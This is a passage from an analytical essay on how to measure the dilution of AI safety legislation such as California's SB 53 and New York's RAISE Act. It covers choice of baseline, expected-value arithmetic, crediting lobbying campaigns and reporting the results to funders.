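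The leaders refused to accept a copy of SB 53, although in the spatial model they should have preferred it to a veto, by 32 points to 30. They may have been bluffing, but they could also have had good reason to fear that a copy would make stronger laws elsewhere less likely. One of Lapowsky's sources feared that SB 53, which "was always meant to be a floor", would become the ceiling. The head of Tech:NYC told City & State that matching laws in the two states would create a national standard, which she welcomed. If a copy would have had that effect on other laws, and the leaders valued the harm at more than 2 points, they were right to prefer a veto. After the agreement, Bores said it had proved that SB 53 was not the ceiling, which suggests that this concern was real.

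The drafts the two sides exchanged between December 9 and 19 would be the best evidence of Hochul's limit. They would show whether legislators ever insisted on the release ban, and what she offered in return for dropping it.

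## Which baseline suits which purpose?

The question should determine the baseline, but people often use whichever comparison is easiest to make. On the first set of scores, the RAISE Act lost 73% of the strength of the bill that legislators passed, but still added 8 points to what a veto would have left. Someone who wants to know how much the governor's rewrite removed needs the first figure, and someone deciding whether the act was worth having needs the second.

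| Question | Suitable baseline | Obvious alternative | Error the alternative produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the law achieve? | A forecast of what would have happened without it | Introduced draft | A useful law looks like a failure if its sponsor padded the draft |
| What did opponents remove? | Earlier drafts, compared clause by clause | Advocates' ideal | Opponents get the blame for leaving out provisions the bill never had |
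| How well did the sponsor bargain? | The strongest text that could have passed | Introduced draft | Sponsors look better the less they ask for |
| How much risk remains? | A stated level of safety, such as a named group's ideal | No law | A real improvement passes for sufficient protection |
| What should a funder expect from the next campaign? | Forecasts of the same process with and without the campaign | Average loss between draft and law in past bills | The forecast depends on how much earlier sponsors exaggerated |

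A single article can raise several of these questions. In September 2025, Transformer called SB 53 watered down compared with SB 1047 and reported that the bill had just lost its own audit requirement. It also noted that most companies covered by the bill already published similar documents, and judged the bill probably too weak to protect against existential risks. All four points can be true, but they can't be combined into one verdict on the bill.

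### What the law achieved and what risk remains

Most frontier developers, though not Meta, had already signed the EU's code of practice, according to Transformer. The code obliges them to write safety frameworks and reports on their models, but not to publish these documents in full. For those companies, SB 53 mainly added publication and a Californian penalty for breaking their own rules. Comparing SB 53 with SB 1047 would not reveal this modest gain.

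The size of the gain also depends on what the law is for. The online post *What are the theories of change behind SB53 and the RAISE act?* asks whether the two laws are essentially symbolic, useful in themselves, or groundwork for something stronger. If they are groundwork, most of their value lies in later laws, and an analyst has to forecast whether those laws would have passed anyway.

A small law can lead to larger ones or make them less likely. A Stanford Social Innovation Review article on evaluating advocacy credits state welfare reforms of the 1980s and early 1990s with emboldening politicians to attempt national changes. But it also warns that a modest law can persuade politicians that they have dealt with a problem, and exhaust the campaigners who would have pushed for more. Laws can also erode after they pass, as the Tax Reform Act of 1986 did, so an estimate made on the day of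 signing has to include a guess about how long the law will last.

A law can greatly reduce risk and still leave a lot of it. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year without a law and 0.8% with it. The law cuts the yearly risk by a fifth, but the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is still about 7.7%, compared with 9.6% without the law. A legislator should look at the reduction when deciding how to vote, and at the remaining 7.7% risk when deciding whether to write another bill.

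Strength scores can't replace such risk estimates, because clauses depend on each other. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. If so, removing the audits also weakened the duty to follow a safety framework, even though its wording became no weaker. A law that scores half as many points as the advocates' ideal may prevent much less than half as much harm.

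### What opponents removed and how the sponsor bargained

Earlier drafts are the best evidence of what a bill lost, but some amendments fix flaws in the draft. According to a 2025 commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, critics found early drafts of SB 1047 too vague about when an AI system had meaningfully caused a disaster, and the sponsors responded. A clearer definition may cover fewer cases and still make the law easier to enforce.

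SB 53's late amendments include similar cases. California State Assembly staff listed new exemptions for lawful federal activity, for information already public in much the same form, and for losses in equity value. The bill counted damage of more than $1 billion as catastrophic, so someone might otherwise have argued that a fall in a company's share price qualified. Exempting equity losses probably took little protection away from the public, whereas removing the audits weakened the bill.

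A provision can also disappear from one bill and pass in another. Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, followed 538 energy policies through the 2007–2008 US Congress by comparing the wording of bill sections. Each policy appeared in three bills on average. For example, an extension of the solar energy tax credit was in an energy bill that failed, but Congress later passed it in the financial industry bailout. Anyone who followed only the energy bill would have counted the tax credit as a loss.

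The amount opponents removed from a bill does not measure how badly the sponsor bargained, because it can include clauses that no sponsor could have saved and it leaves out clauses that the sponsor never proposed but nobody would have opposed. Suppose a cautious sponsor files a bill that scores 22 and gets a law that scores 20, when a text scoring 40 could have passed. Opponents removed 2 points, or 9% of the bill, but the sponsor missed 20 of the 40 attainable points, 18 of which were never in the bill.

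### The law's effect and the advocates' effect

A law's effect is the difference between what happens with the law and what would have happened without it. The advocates' effect is the difference between what the legislative process produces with their campaign and what it would have produced otherwise. Suppose a law adds 20 points of protection. If the bill had a 70% chance of passing without the campaign and an 80% chance with it, the campaign added 0.1 × 20, or 2 points on average. A group that claims all 20 assumes the bill had no chance without the campaign.

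Animal Ask, a research group that studies lobbying for animals, reviewed the academic literature to find out how much lobbying raises a policy's chance of success. It found 16 papers that estimated a success rate. Fourteen were observational, and their estimates clustered around 50%. Animal Ask suspects this is because most issues have a winning and a losing side, so about half of all lobbying efforts succeed regardless of how effective lobbying is. Groups also prefer to lobby when they expect to win, which makes lobbying look more effective than it is.

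Only one of the two experiments had a control group. In that experiment, an anti-smoking coalition in New Hampshire emailed 72 state legislators about a bill for smoke-free workplaces and left out 71 others. Of the legislators who got the emails, 62% voted against shelving the bill, compared with 48% of the rest. On final passage, 50% and 42% voted for it. With groups this small, chance could easily produce a gap of 8 points. Animal Ask concluded that the literature could not support an estimate of what lobbying adds.

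Later experiments give more reason for caution. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) worked with three lobbyists in two state legislatures and randomly chose which legislators received the lobbyists' policy information on each bill. In four experiments, the information had no detectable effect on whether legislators cosponsored bills or tweeted in support. In one of those experiments, legislators became more likely to cosponsor when a legislative staffer gave them the same information.

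We can learn little from these experiments about bargaining over a bill's text, since cosponsoring and tweeting are only signs of support. Three of the four also left out legislative leaders, who have the most power to change a bill. In one of those three, the lobbyist considered some leaders too important to risk not lobbying them.

Estimates of lobbying's effect on whether legislation passes vary widely. Kang calculated that lobbying by energy companies changed a policy's chance of enactment by only 0.05 percentage points on average. Meng, in *Political lobbying and climate policy*, describes a study estimating that corporate lobbying cut the 2009 Waxman–Markey climate bill's chance of passing by 13 points. The bill had a 55% chance without the lobbying and a 42% chance with it, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*.

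Meng and a coauthor used a betting market to track the bill's chances. They checked whether the share prices of companies that lobbied rose or fell when passage became more likely, to see whether investors expected each company to gain or lose. They then used a model of competitive lobbying to calculate that the bill would have had a 55% chance without lobbying, so that figure depends on the model being right.

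The two results can both be correct. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on Waxman–Markey, while about 72% of Kang's policies never got out of committee. A funder of AI campaigns shouldn't apply either result directly, because both measure whether energy and climate policies passed in Congress, not how strong those policies were. In a later article, *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment*, Kang named lobbying's effect on the content of legislation as a topic for future research. For AI laws, that effect may matter more than the effect on passage.

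Several groups can also claim the same success. In California, organizations can sponsor a bill alongside the legislator who writes it, and SB 53 had three sponsors, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee: Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Suppose a 20-point law would have failed if any one of its three sponsors had withdrawn. Each could then claim 20 points, or 60 in total. If any two would have been enough, none would get credit, because losing one would have changed nothing. A funder that supports all three should ask what they achieved together instead of adding up their separate claims.

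### Counting the same opposition twice

A funder considering a future campaign has to allow for both failure and dilution. Suppose a bill would add 80 points if it passed intact, which has a probability of 0.1. It has a 0.4 probability of passing in a weaker form worth 30 points, and otherwise it fails. Its expected value is

0.1 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 20

The chance of intact passage is only 0.1 because opponents will probably weaken or defeat the bill. Multiplying 0.1 × 80 by 37.5%, the share of their strength (30/80) that bills like this one usually keep, therefore counts the same opposition twice. The result of 3 points also leaves out the weaker law, which supplies 12 of the 20 points.

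| Calculation | Result | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 | 20 | None |
| 0.1 × 80 × 37.5% | 3 | Counts opposition twice and omits the weaker law |
| 0.5 × 80 × 37.5% | 15 | Treats the intact bill as if it had been weakened |
| 0.5 × 80 | 40 | Ignores dilution |

Using a retained share is correct if the share is an average over all the ways the bill might pass. Here the bill has a 0.5 chance of passing in some form. It keeps everything in one-fifth of those cases and 37.5% in the other four-fifths, so the average is 50%. Then 0.5 × 80 × 50% gives 20 again. Listing the possible outcomes separately is safer, because the analyst can see what each probability covers.

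Analysts who estimate the value of charitable programs often multiply discounts together. In a discussion of *A systematic framework for assessing discounts*, a guide to adjusting the results of randomized trials, a commenter recommended multiplying because the effects "act independently". That may be reasonable when the discounts reflect separate problems in a trial. But in a legislature, the same opponents can weaken a bill or defeat it, and weakening it may persuade them to let it pass. If the sponsor in this example refused every concession and the weaker law became impossible, the expected value would fall from 20 points to 8.

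The 20 points are still the value of the bill, not of the campaign. Suppose that without the campaign, the intact bill would have a 0.05 chance of passing and the weaker one a 0.3 chance. The expected value would then be 0.05 × 80 + 0.3 × 30, or 13 points, so the campaign adds 7. If the campaign costs $700,000, the funder pays $100,000 per point. Crediting it with all 20 points would make the cost per point appear to be $35,000, while using the double-counted figure of 3 points would make it appear to be about $233,000. These errors could lead a funder to back a poor campaign or reject a good one.

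### Why past losses forecast badly

An average of past losses would be a good guide to the next bill if every sponsor padded by the same proportion. When padding varies, the average mixes political opposition with bargaining style. The sincere 40-point bill and the padded 80-point bill discussed earlier both became 30-point laws, so they lost 25% and 62.5%, an average of about 44%.

A funder who applies that average will expect the next sincere bill of 40 points to become a law that scores 22.5, and the next padded bill of 80 points to become one that scores 45. If the legislature hasn't changed, both will again end at 30, which the funder could have predicted from the final scores of the past laws alone.

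Using the average also rewards exaggeration. If applicants learn that a funder deducts 44% from whatever their draft bill demands, they can double the forecast by doubling the demands. The average loss in later bills will then rise, and the funder may respond with a larger deduction, which encourages more exaggeration.

Past success rates also depend on whether they count bills or policies. In Kang's data, only 5 of the 445 energy bills became law, or 1.1%, but 45 of the 538 policies did, or 8.4%. An advocate who wants an audit requirement enacted somewhere should use the rate for policies, while one who needs a particular bill to pass should use the rate for bills. The rates also vary with who introduces the bill. Animal Ask examined animal bills from one term of Australia's federal parliament and one term of the New South Wales parliament, and found that every government bill had passed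 and every bill from other members had failed. The group doubted that such findings would apply in other countries.

The Stanford Social Innovation Review article argues that a tactic's past success is a poor guide to whether it will work again, because opponents learn to counter it. Mass phone calls to Congress lost most of their effect once everyone was making them. The article advises funders to spread their money over many efforts, judge the results together over a long period, and evaluate the skill of organizations instead of single campaigns. This keeps funders from reading too much into one lucky win. But a funder who can always wait longer may never have to admit that a grant failed, so long-term judgment works better alongside forecasts with deadlines.

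Animal Ask suggests asking experts or superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions). Experts know the legislature, but their accuracy has usually not been tested, and many hesitate to give probabilities. Superforecasters have been tested, but they may miss facts about the legislature that local lobbyists know. A funder could ask experts to describe the versions of a bill that might pass, then ask superforecasters for the probability of each, with and without the campaign.

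Only one of those forecasts can be checked, because if the funder pays for the campaign, nobody will observe what would have happened without it. The funder can still test the forecasters by keeping their predictions for campaigns it turned down. If bills they gave a 20% chance of passing without support pass about 20% of the time when nobody else funds the campaign, their estimates deserve more trust.

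### How to report dilution

An analyst should choose and date the baseline before the outcome is known. In early September 2025, the former White House AI adviser Dean Ball told Transformer that SB 53 had roughly a 75% chance of becoming law by the end of the month. Newsom signed it on September 29. Ball's forecast included a probability and a deadline, so anyone could check it. But the audit requirement had already been removed from the bill when he made it. To judge the bargaining over that requirement, an analyst would also have needed his estimate for the version with audits.

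The dated record should list the voluntary practices and other laws the analyst expects in the no-law outcome. If a president later signs an unexpected order, the analyst can publish a new estimate beside the old one. Readers can then tell whether the forecast changed because of new events or to make the law look better.

The published result should compare the law with several baselines and give the change in points beside each percentage. Readers need to know the scale to interpret the points, so the report should also show how many points each major clause received.

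The report should name the scorers and say who paid them and whether they took a side on the bill, because people who worked on a bill are not neutral judges of the result. In *Biased self-perception in an elite epistemic community*, Lyons, McKay and Reifler used interviews that asked 776 American lobbyists how many of their objectives they had achieved on particular proposals. When the outcome was the opposite of what they wanted, lobbyists said 16% of the time that they had achieved all their objectives. Those with higher incomes tended to overrate their success, while those working for public interest groups tended to underrate theirs.

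The average rating from everyone on the same side had a correlation of 0.63 with the actual outcome, compared with 0.37 for individual ratings. Lyons and colleagues studied judgments of success, not scores for legal texts, so this is only indirect support for using several scorers. Averaging can't remove a bias that a whole side shares, so a report on an AI bill should use scorers from both sides and print their scores separately if they disagree. Ideally, they would score the clauses before knowing which ones became law.

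### Does this let each side pick its own figure?

A report with five figures lets a campaigner quote a large loss and a sponsor quote a gain. Journalists have little space, and many will print only one figure. If there were a single official figure, both sides would fight over the choice of its baseline instead. The losing side would then calculate its own figure anyway, probably without saying how.

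Publishing the full set of figures makes selective quotation easier to expose. If a sponsor quotes only the gain over no law, a reporter can look up the same scorers' estimate of what was attainable. The analyst can also narrow the choice of figures by naming the main question in advance. A study of how well a sponsor bargained should lead with the comparison to the attainable text, even if the loss from the introduced draft would make a better headline. Readers can then tell when someone quotes a figure that answers a different question.

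The list of baselines should be short and settled before the vote, since an analyst who can keep adding comparisons will eventually find one to support any conclusion. Some disagreements will remain even then. For example, the two sets of scores for the RAISE Act differed on how much the governor's rewrite had weakened the bill, and a report that gave only one set would have hidden that difference.
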